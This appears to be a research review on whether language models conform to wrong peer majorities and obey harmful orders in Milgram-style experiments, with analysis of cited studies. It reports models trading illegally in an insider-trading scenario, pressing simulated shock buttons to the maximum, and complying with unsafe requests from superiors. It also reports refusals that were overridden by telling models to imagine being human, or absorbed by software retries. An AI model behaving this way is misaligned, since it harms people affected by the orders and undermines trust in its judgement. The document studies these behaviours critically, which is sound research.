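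The same reasoning applies to other things a study samples. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on finding passages in news articles that could trigger a reader's biases, uses the article as its unit, so the sample size for its significance tests is 50 articles, however many answers the models give. For a claim about language models in general, the unit is the model. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 2.8 million responses in a study of eight biases, but the number of models it tested, 45, matters more for such a claim.

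### What a study should vary

At a minimum, a study should vary the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, the answer format, the temperature and the model version. It should use several paraphrases of the prompt, and at least one version with a different meaning that should change the answer.

Reversing the order of the options can change how often a model refuses to answer, as well as which option it picks. When Himmelreich replaced "Yes or No" with "No or Yes" in the footbridge prompt, o3's refusals fell from 55% to 28% and its "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%. If researchers use both orders equally often, a simple preference for the first option should largely cancel out in the average.

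Answer format includes the labels on the options and whether the model must commit to one. Lin cites a test in which GPT-4 declined to say whether a character knew something, but answered correctly when asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know. A strict yes-or-no format would have made the model look less capable than it was.

When Libert and colleagues ran an insider-trading scenario at 11 temperature settings, temperature had no effect on some models and a very large effect on others. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B refused to trade illegally at every setting. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of zero and 53.3% at 0.6. Testing only at zero would have missed most of DeepSeek's misconduct. Some current models don't let users set the temperature. For these models, the software in *BAIT* resent the request without a setting, so they ran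 at the provider's default.

Testing every combination of these factors is practical. Five wordings, two orders, two formats, three temperatures and two model versions make 120 combinations. Running each one 100 times with the social pressure and 100 times without it produces 24,000 short answers. But about six of the 120 combinations would show a significant effect at the 5% level even if the pressure did nothing, so researchers should decide in advance which comparison they will rely on, as both Lin and Himmelreich recommend.

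Recording the version number may not be enough to identify the model. In March 2026, Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same trolley prompt on two dates nine days apart, with the same version and settings, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. He suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or some other part of the system around the model. OpenAI returns a code with each answer to identify the system's configuration, but Himmelreich hadn't saved the codes, so he couldn't check.

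## Conformity: do models yield to social pressure or use others' answers as evidence?

An engineer whose agent keeps copying its peers' mistakes needs to know why, because the remedies differ. If the model treats its peers' answers as evidence (informational influence), telling it how reliable those answers are should help. Letting it answer in private should help if it is instead responding to approval or disapproval (normative influence). The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew this distinction in 1955 to explain why people conform.

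Asch's experiment suggested normative influence because the task was so easy that students, who almost never erred alone, had little need of other people's opinions. The same reasoning applies to a language-model version only if researchers first show that the model is as certain as the students were. The peers' answers also reach the model as text in its prompt. Five wrong answers provide evidence and possibly a social cue, but they also repeat the same letter five times. The model could therefore conform simply by copying that letter, a possibility Deutsch and Gerard had no reason to consider.

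### When following a majority is correct

Suppose a model is 70% sure that the answer is A rather than B. Five peers, who work independently and are each right 70% of the time, all say B. The model starts with odds of 3 to 7 for B, and each peer multiplies those odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3:

odds for B = (3/7) × (7/3)⁵ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30

The model should switch to B and be about 97% sure of it. An experiment in which the peers are always wrong will score this switch as a failure, even though B was the best answer the model could give with the information it had.

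If the five peers all copied the same source, they count as one. The odds are then (3/7) × (7/3) = 1, and the model has no reason to prefer either answer. Most real groups fall between this case and full independence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for sources whose errors are normally distributed and share a correlation ρ, in which k sources count as k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, five peers count as about 2.3, ten count as 2.7, and no number of them counts as more than about 3.3. This matters for groups of agents because agents built on the same model make correlated errors (*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, 2026).

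A model that is 99.99% sure of A should keep that answer. Its initial odds are 9,999 to 1 in favour of A, and the five independent peers reduce them by a factor of only (7/3)⁵, or about 69, to about 145 to 1. It would take eleven such peers to justify switching.

This last result depends on the peers being right only 70% of the time. Almost everyone can match lines, and five independent peers who are each right 99% of the time would outweigh even near-certainty. But a sensible observer would also suspect a trick or a shared mistake. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something makes all five give the same wrong answer, their agreement can shift the odds by a factor of at most about 1,000, and A is still favored by about 10 to 1. So even on an easy task, the right response depends on how reliable and independent the model assumes its peers are, and few prompts in conformity experiments include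 that information.

Current models can do this arithmetic when the prompt supplies the numbers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali gave four of them six reports from two sources, and stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without further instruction. Telling them to count each source only once made their answers worse, because they followed the instruction in all 744 problems and discarded good evidence.

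Weaker models can treat reports as independent evidence even when told that they share a source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small models judged claims about invented people. They accepted far more false claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, and ignored a note that all the reports reprinted one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account.

### Uncertain models conform more

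If models use their peers' answers as evidence, they should conform most where they are least certain. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on BenchForm, 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning. Six scripted peers answered before the model. The conformity rate was the share of questions that the model got right alone but wrong in the group. The table shows the largest model from each of five families.

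| Model | Peers wrong, no history | Peers right in earlier rounds, now wrong | Peers wrong in earlier rounds, now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Peers with a good record misled four of the five models more often than peers with no record did, as informational influence would predict. The last column shows how often a model abandoned its correct answer when the peers also gave that answer, apparently because the peers had been wrong before. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, although the model was moving away from the group. The average across the three columns therefore combines cases where a model followed the majority with cases where it distrusted the majority.

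BenchForm also compares a question asked on its own with the same question inside a group discussion, so some of the errors may come from the longer prompt. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, controlled for this by running small Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models in conversations with up to nine other participants. For factual questions, they kept only those the model had answered correctly alone. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell sharply when the others all gave the same wrong answer, but adding more participants made little difference when they gave a random mixture of wrong answers.

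Zhu and colleagues also measured how much probability each model gave its original answer. Models were significantly less confident on questions where they later conformed at least once than on questions where they never did. Across 57 subjects, from law to machine learning, Llama 3 8B conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity. The conformity test left out questions that Llama had originally got wrong, so those errors can't explain the correlation.

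In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) found a similar pattern in six recent models. Each model filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times to measure how often it chose each word. It then answered a multiple-choice question between the word it had chosen most often and an alternative, first without seeing other answers and then after reading that up to ten participants had all picked the alternative.

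Ten participants raised the alternative word's share by an average of 49 percentage points when the model had often written that word itself. The increase was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that meant nearly the same thing, 24 points for a looser match, and about 0 for a word with a very different meaning. For words the models already used, the increase was smallest for Claude Opus 5.5, at 33 points, and largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 73.

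Rajasekaran and Vasileiou label the words a model already used "informational" and the others "normative", but say the labels don't imply that a model feels social pressure. The experiment didn't vary approval, so the labels aren't evidence of why the model conformed. Measuring changes in percentage points can also make a large effect look small. If the group multiplies a word's odds by six, the word's share could rise from 40% to 80%, or only from 0.1% to 0.6%. The result for distant words may therefore mean only that the model started out nearly certain.

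The average effect hardly changed between five and ten participants. Five more independent peers should have shifted the odds further, unless the model was already close to its limit. But one would expect this plateau if the models treated participants as sharing errors with one another.

### Strong conformity on easy images

Bose's models ignored a unanimous wrong majority on the line task unless the prompt named the experiment. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for 12 open-weight models that can read images. The models matched lines, colours or numbers of dots, and the experimenters kept only images that a model, answering alone, got right with a measured probability of 1. As the number of wrong participants in the prompt rose towards ten, some models gave the wrong answer almost every time.

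The task format probably explains part of the difference. Bose stated the lengths as numbers, so the model could check the answer exactly. Bellina and colleagues used pictures, and a model can pick the right option every time even when its margin over the wrong one is small. Among the images they selected, conformity rose steadily as the two options became harder to tell apart, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in the model they studied most closely.

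They also report that confidence made no consistent difference, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. However, they measured confidence by the raw score, or logit, that a model gives the correct answer. Adding the same amount to every option's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one option's raw score is a poor measure of certainty. The gap between the two options' scores would have been better.

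Models may also give their own knowledge too little weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a tool, a user or another agent suggests an answer. They describe the result as:

log odds after = w × log odds before + effect of the suggestion

A rational observer has w = 1, because new evidence is no reason to discount what one already knew. On arithmetic problems, the nine models tested had w between 0.20 and 0.65.

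If the same discount applied to the earlier example, it could make the model abandon the correct answer. With w = 0.4, the 99.99% sure model behaves as if its odds were about 40 to 1 (9,999^0.4) instead of 9,999 to 1. The five peers' combined evidence, worth 69 to 1, would then lead it to choose B. With w = 0.65, it would still choose A. A model can therefore follow a majority on an easy question without any sensitivity to approval, and models with different values of w can answer the same question differently. Kawada and Kellis didn't test majorities on line tasks, so this remains a possible explanation.

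### Which sources carry most weight

Bellina and colleagues tested social impact theory, which holds that influence grows with the number of sources, their strength (such as authority) and their immediacy (closeness in space, time or social group). The models' results broadly fitted the theory. Conformity fell markedly when one answer in five was correct and almost disappeared when the answers were evenly split, much as Asch's students conformed less when they had a partner. But most models kept conforming more as the group grew, whereas conformity in people levels off at three or four opponents.

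Authoritative sources such as scientists and judges raised conformity by about 15% on average, and children and chatbots had less influence than unlabelled participants. The effects of number and strength are both compatible with informational influence, because more people and better-informed people provide more evidence. The effect of immediacy is harder to explain that way, because models conformed more to members of their own group even when the groups were identified only by letters, such as "Group X", with increases of up to nearly 60%. A letter gives no evidence about who is right, though a model may have learned from human text that people trust their own group.

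Breaking a majority didn't always help in other experiments. When one of BenchForm's six peers stopped agreeing with the rest, Qwen2 72B's conformity in the trust condition rose from about 30% to 39.9%. With Llama 3 70B, reducing the majority from six to three cut the error rate from 69.9% to 32.6%, but only in the condition where the model was rejecting correct answers. Engineers who add one dissenting agent should test the effect on the model they are using.

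*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compared the influence of friends, human experts and other language models. Four models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets after reading that up to nine sources had agreed on an answer. That answer was right half the time, whichever kind of source gave it. When nine experts agreed on a wrong answer, the models followed them 36.5% of the time on reading comprehension, 39.0% on questions that needed several steps of reasoning, and 63.9% on moral judgements. When the nine sources were other language models, the rates were 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%. Friends had about the same influence as language models.

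For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could read the probabilities directly. Nine wrong experts shifted the natural log of the odds by 7.97, nine language models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. Divided by nine, these are the shifts a rational observer would make for each source if the sources were independent and experts were right 71% of the time, language models 60% and friends 56%. The deference to experts therefore looks fairly reasonable. The experts were no better than chance, but the prompt didn't include that information.

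When a user's friend and another language model disagreed, and this changed the model's answer, it moved towards the friend only 28% to 40% of the time. This is some evidence for informational influence, because a model trying to please others might be expected to favour friends over software. However, the friends were the user's, not the model's, and would never see the answer.

### What happens when the prompt states reliability

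*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how reliable the clue and the advisers were, so the models didn't have to guess. Both were equally reliable, at 55% in a legal case, 66.7% in a medical one and 70% in an investment decision. The experimenters then estimated how much weight the models gave each piece of information, where 1 is the rational amount.

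| Stated reliability | Weight on private clue | Weight on each human adviser | Weight on each AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (legal) | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| 66.7% (medical) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 70% (investment) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The study interprets the high weight in the legal case as a "normative-like" response that appears when uncertainty is high, though no adviser could approve or disapprove of anything. A simpler explanation that fits the numbers is that the models adjusted too little to the advisers' stated reliability, so they overrated weak advisers and underrated strong ones. Converted back into probabilities, the weights imply that the models treated advisers who were right 55% of the time as about 58% reliable, 66.7% advisers as 61% reliable, and 70% advisers as 65% reliable. Each reliability level appeared in only one scenario, so the legal setting itself may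 also have affected the weights.

The models gave human and AI advisers almost identical weight, whereas the expert label had a strong effect in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but labels may matter mainly as hints about reliability, and lose their influence once the prompt states how reliable each adviser is.

### Answers that other people can see

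Bellina and colleagues tested for normative influence directly by telling models either that the other participants would see their answer or that it would stay private. They used 100 paraphrases of each message. Most of the 12 models conformed significantly more when the answer was public. The peers' answers were equally informative in both conditions, so informational influence alone should have produced no difference.

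Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question with no right answer. A model took part in a meeting of 20 people to decide whether to display a banana or an apple. In the prompt, they gave it a private preference for one fruit and told it that some colleagues preferred the other. Four of the six models switched more often in a named ballot than in a secret one.

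GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot, but switched much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. It also responded when the colleagues were people it would keep working with. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of these changes, or to a statement that the colleagues had seen the room and knew its lighting. This sign that the colleagues had better information increased conformity in the other five models.

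These are the strongest results in favour of normative influence, but they have weaknesses. Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times, but five of the six models had a temperature of 0 or 0.1, so those models' runs are close to repetitions of the same answer. The conditions usually differed by a single sentence. Telling a model that a vote will affect its performance review may also hint at what the user wants, as the word "conformity" might in Bose's named prompts. The model could also be predicting what an employee would do in that meeting.

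Bito and colleagues also found that the named ballot and the better-informed colleagues changed activity in the earlier layers of Llama 3.1 70B in different directions. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different mechanisms. But the two prompts contained different sentences, which would produce different activity even if the mechanism were the same.

### Giving in while still representing the original answer

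Psychologists distinguish public compliance from private acceptance. Someone who gives the wrong answer while still believing the right one has complied, which usually points to normative influence. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for a similar split inside four open-weight models.

Ni and Zou used questions with an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. The models switched to the wrong answer 8% to 90% of the time. Using a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, Ni and Zou checked whether "Spain" was among the 100 most prominent words as the model began its new answer.

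In three of the four models that gave in to the majority, the original middle step was still present more often than an unrelated one, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5 4B and by 22 and 24 points in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B, which gave in most often, showed almost no difference at first. When Ni and Zou hid the model's earlier answer, all four showed a difference, of between 25 and 43 points. The question alone was therefore enough to activate the middle step inside the model, even as the model stated the majority's answer.

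In a person this might suggest an effort to fit in, but it isn't good evidence that a model wants approval, because models evidently often know better and still answer wrongly, even when no group is present. Kawada and Kellis found that models correctly rejected a suggested answer to a logic problem when asked to check it, then adopted the same answer in 93% to 100% of cases when solving the problem. Ni and Zou describe what they found as a represented premise, not a belief.

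Hiding Qwen3.5 4B's earlier answer also raised its conformity rate from 8% to 89%. Keeping an agent's first answer in its prompt may therefore be an easy way to protect against a wrong majority, at least for some models. The result is consistent with plain copying, because the model can repeat its earlier answer when that answer is visible.

Zhu and colleagues found more direct evidence of copying. Llama 3 8B attended heavily to the repeated letters in its peers' answers. When the researchers replaced the individual answers with one sentence saying that all the participants had chosen B, conformity fell substantially. The group was still unanimous, so both the social pressure and the evidence from its answers should have remained. They also found that models conformed less after instruction tuning, a part of post-training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on human approval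 makes models conform.

### Groups with nothing to learn from each other

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), by De Marzo and two co-authors, tested conformity when other agents' answers gave no evidence for either option. Each agent in a group held one of two opinions, which were just random letters. An agent saw everyone's current opinion and chose again, and the process repeated. According to Dolan, groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

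A single formula described every model:

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

P is the probability that an agent picks a given opinion, and m is the group's average opinion, which runs from −1 if everyone holds the other opinion to +1 if everyone holds this one. β, which De Marzo and his co-authors call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the group. In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2 for the majority opinion. With β = 2, an agent joins the majority with 69% probability, so the majority grows. With β = 0.5, the probability is 55%, so the majority shrinks. Agreement can build up only when β is above 1.

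For most models, β fell as the group grew, so beyond a critical size the group no longer agreed. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and attributed this limit to perception. Models recognised a strong majority in a list of any length but struggled to spot a slight one in a long list. A low β may therefore mean that a model miscounted, and more capable models may conform more in this test because they count better.

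Neither informational nor normative influence explains these results well, because no letter is correct and nobody rewards agreement. The agents may be copying the most common letter, or treating the list as a request to coordinate. The result is still useful to engineers because it shows that agents can settle on a shared choice without any reason to prefer it.

### Experiments that would settle the cause

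Researchers could tell the explanations apart by changing one feature of the group at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true.

| Change to the prompt | Peers' answers as evidence | Approval | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer private | No change | Conformity disappears | No change |
| State that peers are right 90% of the time instead of 55% | Conformity rises | No change | No change |
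| State that peers answered by tossing a coin, but will judge the model's answer | Conformity disappears | Conformity remains | Conformity remains |
| State that peers reward people who disagree with them | No change | Conformity falls | No change |
| Replace the peers' answers with one sentence giving the count | No change | No change | Conformity falls |

The coin toss is the most useful of these for testing normative influence, because peers who answer at random can offer approval but no information. Bito and colleagues nearly achieved this separation, but the colleagues in their study still expressed real preferences, and a model might reasonably want the group to get the fruit that most people liked. If the question were factual and the peers answered at random, a model would gain nothing from agreeing except their approval. Running the same prompt without the sentence about judging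 would show how much of the remaining conformity is copying.

The prompts should also state how confident the model was when it answered alone, or researchers should at least measure that confidence. The test should include questions on which the model is 60%, 90% and 99.99% sure. A model that uses its peers' answers as evidence should yield most often at 60% and least often at 99.99%, and should stop yielding when told that all five peers copied the same source.

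A prompt that mentions approval only describes it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues for putting models in groups where other members can actually reward or punish disagreement, and for comparing each model before and after post-training. If a model conformed more only when its peers could cut its share of a reward, whether or not the prompt mentioned approval, a hint in the prompt's wording could not explain the result.

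## Obedience: do models follow harmful orders as Milgram's subjects did?

Milgram's experimenter ordered subjects to act, which doesn't happen in a conformity experiment. AI agents also receive orders from users, other agents and documents presented as authoritative. If models obeyed as people do, engineers could expect many of them to carry out a harmful task when someone in charge insisted, and could look to Milgram's variations on his experiment for ways to prevent it.

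### Simulated subjects

Aher and colleagues first released their version of the shock experiment in 2022, using OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which predates most of today's refusal training. The model wrote the subject's part of the story at each voltage, then, given a second prompt, classified what it had written as a shock or a refusal. After a refusal, a program added the next of Milgram's four prods, restarting from the first at each new voltage.

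Of 100 simulated subjects, 75 went on to 450 volts, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 (65%). Those who stopped early did so at similar voltages in both experiments. Of the 25 simulated subjects who stopped, 23 did so after the 300-volt shock, when the learner pounds on the wall. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the 14 men who disobeyed in Milgram's experiment all stopped between 300 and 375 volts.

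To guard against recall of Milgram's experiment, Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario about keeping a sleepy driver awake. Whenever the driver drove dangerously, the subject had to press a button that briefly submerged her in water. Again, 75 subjects kept obeying after the driver stopped responding, and 25 ended the session early. The model can't have been copying Milgram's wording, but the similar plot may still have prompted recall of his experiment, because the driver protests after 20 submersions and falls silent after two more, on the same schedule as Milgram's learner.

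The scores also depend on how well the model classified its own sentences. In one record, Mr. Lopez gives a shock at 405 volts and "runs out of the room in a panic". The program continued the session until he had refused all four prods at 420 volts.

### Agreeable teachers stop earlier

In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) ran a modified version of this story on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. They described the teacher as extremely high or low in agreeableness or conscientiousness, and ran each personality 50 times. In an earlier study of people, those higher in either trait tended to give stronger shocks.

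The table shows the average step at which the session ended. The step numbers go above 30 because they include questions the learner answers correctly.

| Model | Least agreeable | No personality | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

Lin cites this reversal as a failure of prediction. Conscientiousness made no significant difference. The most agreeable teachers often apologised to the learner and worried about his health, and Zakazov and colleagues suggest that agreeableness acted as a cue to how "good" or "evil" the teacher was. An agreeable person in Milgram's laboratory had both the experimenter and the learner to please, but only the experimenter was in the same room. An engineer who relied on the human finding would avoid agreeable personas to reduce obedience, but in these models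 that would have increased it.

Rewording the introduction left the pattern in place, but updating the model changed the results. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was less willing to give shocks than the May version, and reacted more strongly to the agreeable description. Zakazov and colleagues conclude that post-training can alter the response. They also dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it kept replying that it couldn't pretend. Dropping it is reasonable in a study of simulated people, but a study of models' own obedience will overstate that obedience if it leaves out models that refuse.

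### Eleven models at the shock buttons

In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put the model in the teacher's role. A program played the experimenter and the learner from a fixed script. The model replied "PRESSED" or "REFUSE" on the first line and could add a comment below. It had 12 buttons, while Milgram's machine had 30 switches (Pihlakas and Dagohoy say Milgram's had 20).

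The learner calls the first two shocks barely perceptible. At buttons 7 and 8 he says the shock was very painful, at 9 and 10 he begs to stop, and from 11 he no longer responds. The experimenter has five prods for the whole run, so a sixth refusal ends it. Milgram's prods started over with each refusal, so a subject could refuse at many switches and still reach the last one. In this respect, the language-model version is easier to quit than the original.

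Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran 11 open models 30 times in each of eight conditions, for 2,640 runs. The conditions differed in three ways. The model saw either its own earlier comments or only the words "PRESSED" and "REFUSE". The last prod was either Milgram's "You have no other choice, you must go on" or a threat to shut the model down. In half the conditions, the software pressed every odd-numbered button itself and recorded the press as the model's own.

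The condition closest to Milgram's keeps the comments and has no threat or inserted presses. In it, LFM2-24B reached the last button in 28 of its 30 runs, gpt-oss-20B in 20 and Gemma 3n in 15. MiniMax-M2.5 and gpt-oss-120B got there once each, and the other six models never did. Adding these counts gives 65 of 330 runs, or 19.7%, with 63 of the 65 coming from three models. The same sum for all eight conditions gives 800 of 2,640, or 30.3%:

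| Runs that reached the last button, out of 330 | No inserted presses | Every second press inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Comments kept, no threat | 65 | 101 |
| Comments kept, shutdown threat | 61 | 103 |
| Comments removed, no threat | 105 | 123 |
| Comments removed, shutdown threat | 110 | 132 |

Ten of the 11 models, all but Kimi-K2.5, reached the last button at least once, so the paper's title is accurate if a single run in any condition is enough. But the title is misleading about what usually happened. In the condition closest to Milgram's, the average run ended at about the seventh button. The abstract's statement that most models "reached or approached" the final level fits each model's most extreme run out of 30 much better than its typical run.

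The 19.7% figure depends heavily on which models the researchers included, because it averages a few that usually obey with many that almost never do. Two more models like LFM2-24B would have raised it to 31%, and two more like Kimi-K2.5 would have lowered it to 17%. Comparing it with Milgram's 65% therefore doesn't show that models are less obedient than people.

### Refusals that the software threw away

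The software may have produced some of the recorded obedience. When a reply contained no recognisable press or refusal, the program deleted it from the history and asked again, ending the run only after ten such replies to the same request. In the condition closest to Milgram's, this happened to 38% of replies from gpt-oss-120B and 40% from gpt-oss-20B. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these replies were refusals in the wrong format, but they haven't checked.

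If they are right, the retries could hide a lot of resistance. Suppose a model presses the button in 60% of its replies and refuses in the wrong format in the other 40%. The software will record a press unless the model gives ten wrongly formatted replies in a row, which has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. The model will therefore seem to obey almost every time. The same could happen in any product that repeats a request until it gets a valid reply, so developers need to train models to refuse in the required format.

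The study has other weaknesses. Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran no significance tests and turned content filtering off. They also report that models expressed distress while complying, as Milgram's subjects did, but they haven't counted how often. The models are all open-weight, and several are small, so the counts are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Continuing a pattern or deferring to authority

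Pihlakas and Dagohoy favor the hypothesis that models continue a pattern in the prompt, an explanation that has little to do with authority. After eight presses, the prompt contains a long run of the word "PRESSED", and the model may simply add another, even though pressing now means something much worse than it did at the first button. They compare this to the human tendency to justify a course of action by having already started it.

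Removing the comments made obedience more common. The number of runs that reached the last button rose from 0 to 18 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 15 to 30 for Gemma 3n. The hypothesis predicts this, since removing the comments leaves a cleaner pattern. But the comments also held the model's earlier doubts and reasons, so even a model that was weighing up the situation would have less information to use without them. Ni and Zou saw something similar with conformity, when hiding a model's first answer made it far more likely to adopt the majority's. Whatever the cause, an engineer who shortens an agent's history to save money should be careful about deleting its objections.

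The inserted presses are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they look. Inserting them lengthened the pattern and raised the total from 65 to 101, but it also halved the number of decisions the model made. If a model had a 90% chance of continuing at each button, regardless of what came before, it would reach the end in 28% of runs with 12 decisions (0.9¹²) and 53% with six (0.9⁶). Having fewer decisions could therefore produce this kind of increase without any momentum.

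It is also hard to explain where models began to resist if they were only continuing a pattern. In the condition closest to Milgram's, the first refusal came on average between the eighth and tenth buttons in five of the models, including the three that obeyed most. The learner begins to beg at about that point.

Explaining the results by deference to authority has problems too. In three of the conditions, Gemma 3n pressed the last button in all 30 runs of each. It never refused, so the experimenter never used a prod in those 90 runs, and Gemma was complying with a plain request. The threat of shutdown also made little difference to the totals. Gemma's behavior in those runs isn't good evidence for Pihlakas and Dagohoy's claim that models "are subject to pressure like humans", because it gave every shock without being pressed.

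A control without an authority figure would help to separate these explanations. In such controls with people, almost nobody gave the maximum shock when free to choose the level. Uzelac and Yang report that obedience ranged from 0% to 92.5% across Milgram's variations, depending on factors such as whether the experimenter was present.

To test a model, researchers could keep the quiz, the learner and the buttons, but replace the experimenter with a display that shows which button comes next and states that the teacher may stop at any time. If about 65 of 330 runs still reached the last button, neither orders nor authority would be necessary for that result, and pattern continuation would be a much more plausible explanation. If almost none did, the orders must matter, but perhaps only because developers train models to follow instructions from anyone. In a second control, the same orders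 could come from another volunteer. If obedience dropped, that would be evidence that the experimenter's status matters.

To test the pattern itself, Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest hiding the model's past actions, which should reduce obedience if their hypothesis is right. Researchers could also describe the learner's condition and ask the model to press the twelfth button without having pressed any others. If the model refuses then, but presses it after 11 smaller steps, that would show the effect of gradual escalation that many people take from Milgram's work. Nobody has yet shown this in a version of his experiment for language models.

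### A model told to imagine being human

A University of Haifa study got a much higher figure. In Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, the neuroscientist Ziv Ben-Zion describes 80 runs with agents that included two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. In 79% of the runs, the agent went to 450 volts. His team does not appear to have published a paper yet, and the interview has no results for individual models.

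The 79% is hard to interpret because when a model refused on the grounds that it was an AI system, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. Ben-Zion points out that they didn't tell it how to behave. But the instruction overrode one kind of refusal, and it changed the question from what the model would do to what a person would do. A model that has learned Milgram's result has an obvious answer to the second question, which is that the person would obey. The interview doesn't give the number of runs that needed this instruction, so the rate without it could be slightly lower or much lower.

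What DeepSeek-V3 has a teacher do in a story can differ greatly from what it does as the teacher. In Zakazov and colleagues' third-person story, its teachers rarely withdrew before the learner started pounding on the wall, much like Milgram's men. When Pihlakas and Dagohoy had DeepSeek-V3 press the buttons as the teacher, with its comments kept and no inserted presses, it never reached the last button. The two versions of the experiment differ in several other ways, including how early the learner complains, so the change of role may not be the whole explanation.

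Ben-Zion's team also asked the agents to judge what they had done. The agents rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood they were doing wrong and did it anyway. But the ratings show only that the models can rank shocks by severity when asked, not that they applied that judgement while pressing the buttons or believed anyone was in the next room.

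### Requests from superiors and subordinates

The best evidence on authority itself comes from *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026), an experiment that did not involve shocks. Pairs of models talked to each other in 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One model, sometimes the superior and sometimes the subordinate, made a request that models are supposed to refuse. The requests came from a standard set of unsafe prompts, some as mild as asking for a dirty joke.

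All six models complied more often when the superior asked:

| Model | Subordinate asks | Superior asks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Like people, models in all three families complied more often when a superior made the request. Compliance rose by only 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points, though this is a relative increase of roughly 30% to 60%. The models still refused about nine in ten requests from a superior. Milgram's experimenter kept pressing subjects who refused, so the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable.

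Swapping the roles also changes both the requester's status and the role the answering model plays. When the principal asks the teacher, the model may comply more because it is playing a junior employee, regardless of who asks. Having a teacher make the same request of another teacher would separate the two effects.

The persona's effect might be easy to counteract in some models. *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the GPT models suppressed the effect when told to ignore differences in power, while the open models did not. Milgram had no comparable remedy for people. The effect of status also didn't grow over the conversation. In GPT-5, the gap was 2.2 points after five turns and 2.1 after fifteen.

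Vijjini told Science News, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that models are copying the dynamics of real conversations. As support, Dolan cites a comparison in which later training made almost no difference to the effect. But that comparison was between models with only basic fine-tuning and models further trained on human preferences, so the effect could still have come from the fine-tuning both had.

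This small effect of status fits the persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues, in which social pressure raised compliance but models complied with many objectionable requests without it. Research from 2025 on dishonest instructions also suggests that models often comply without any authority behind the request. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports 13 studies of delegation with more than 8,000 participants. People cheated more when they could delegate the task to an AI agent, particularly when they could set a general goal without spelling out the dishonest part.

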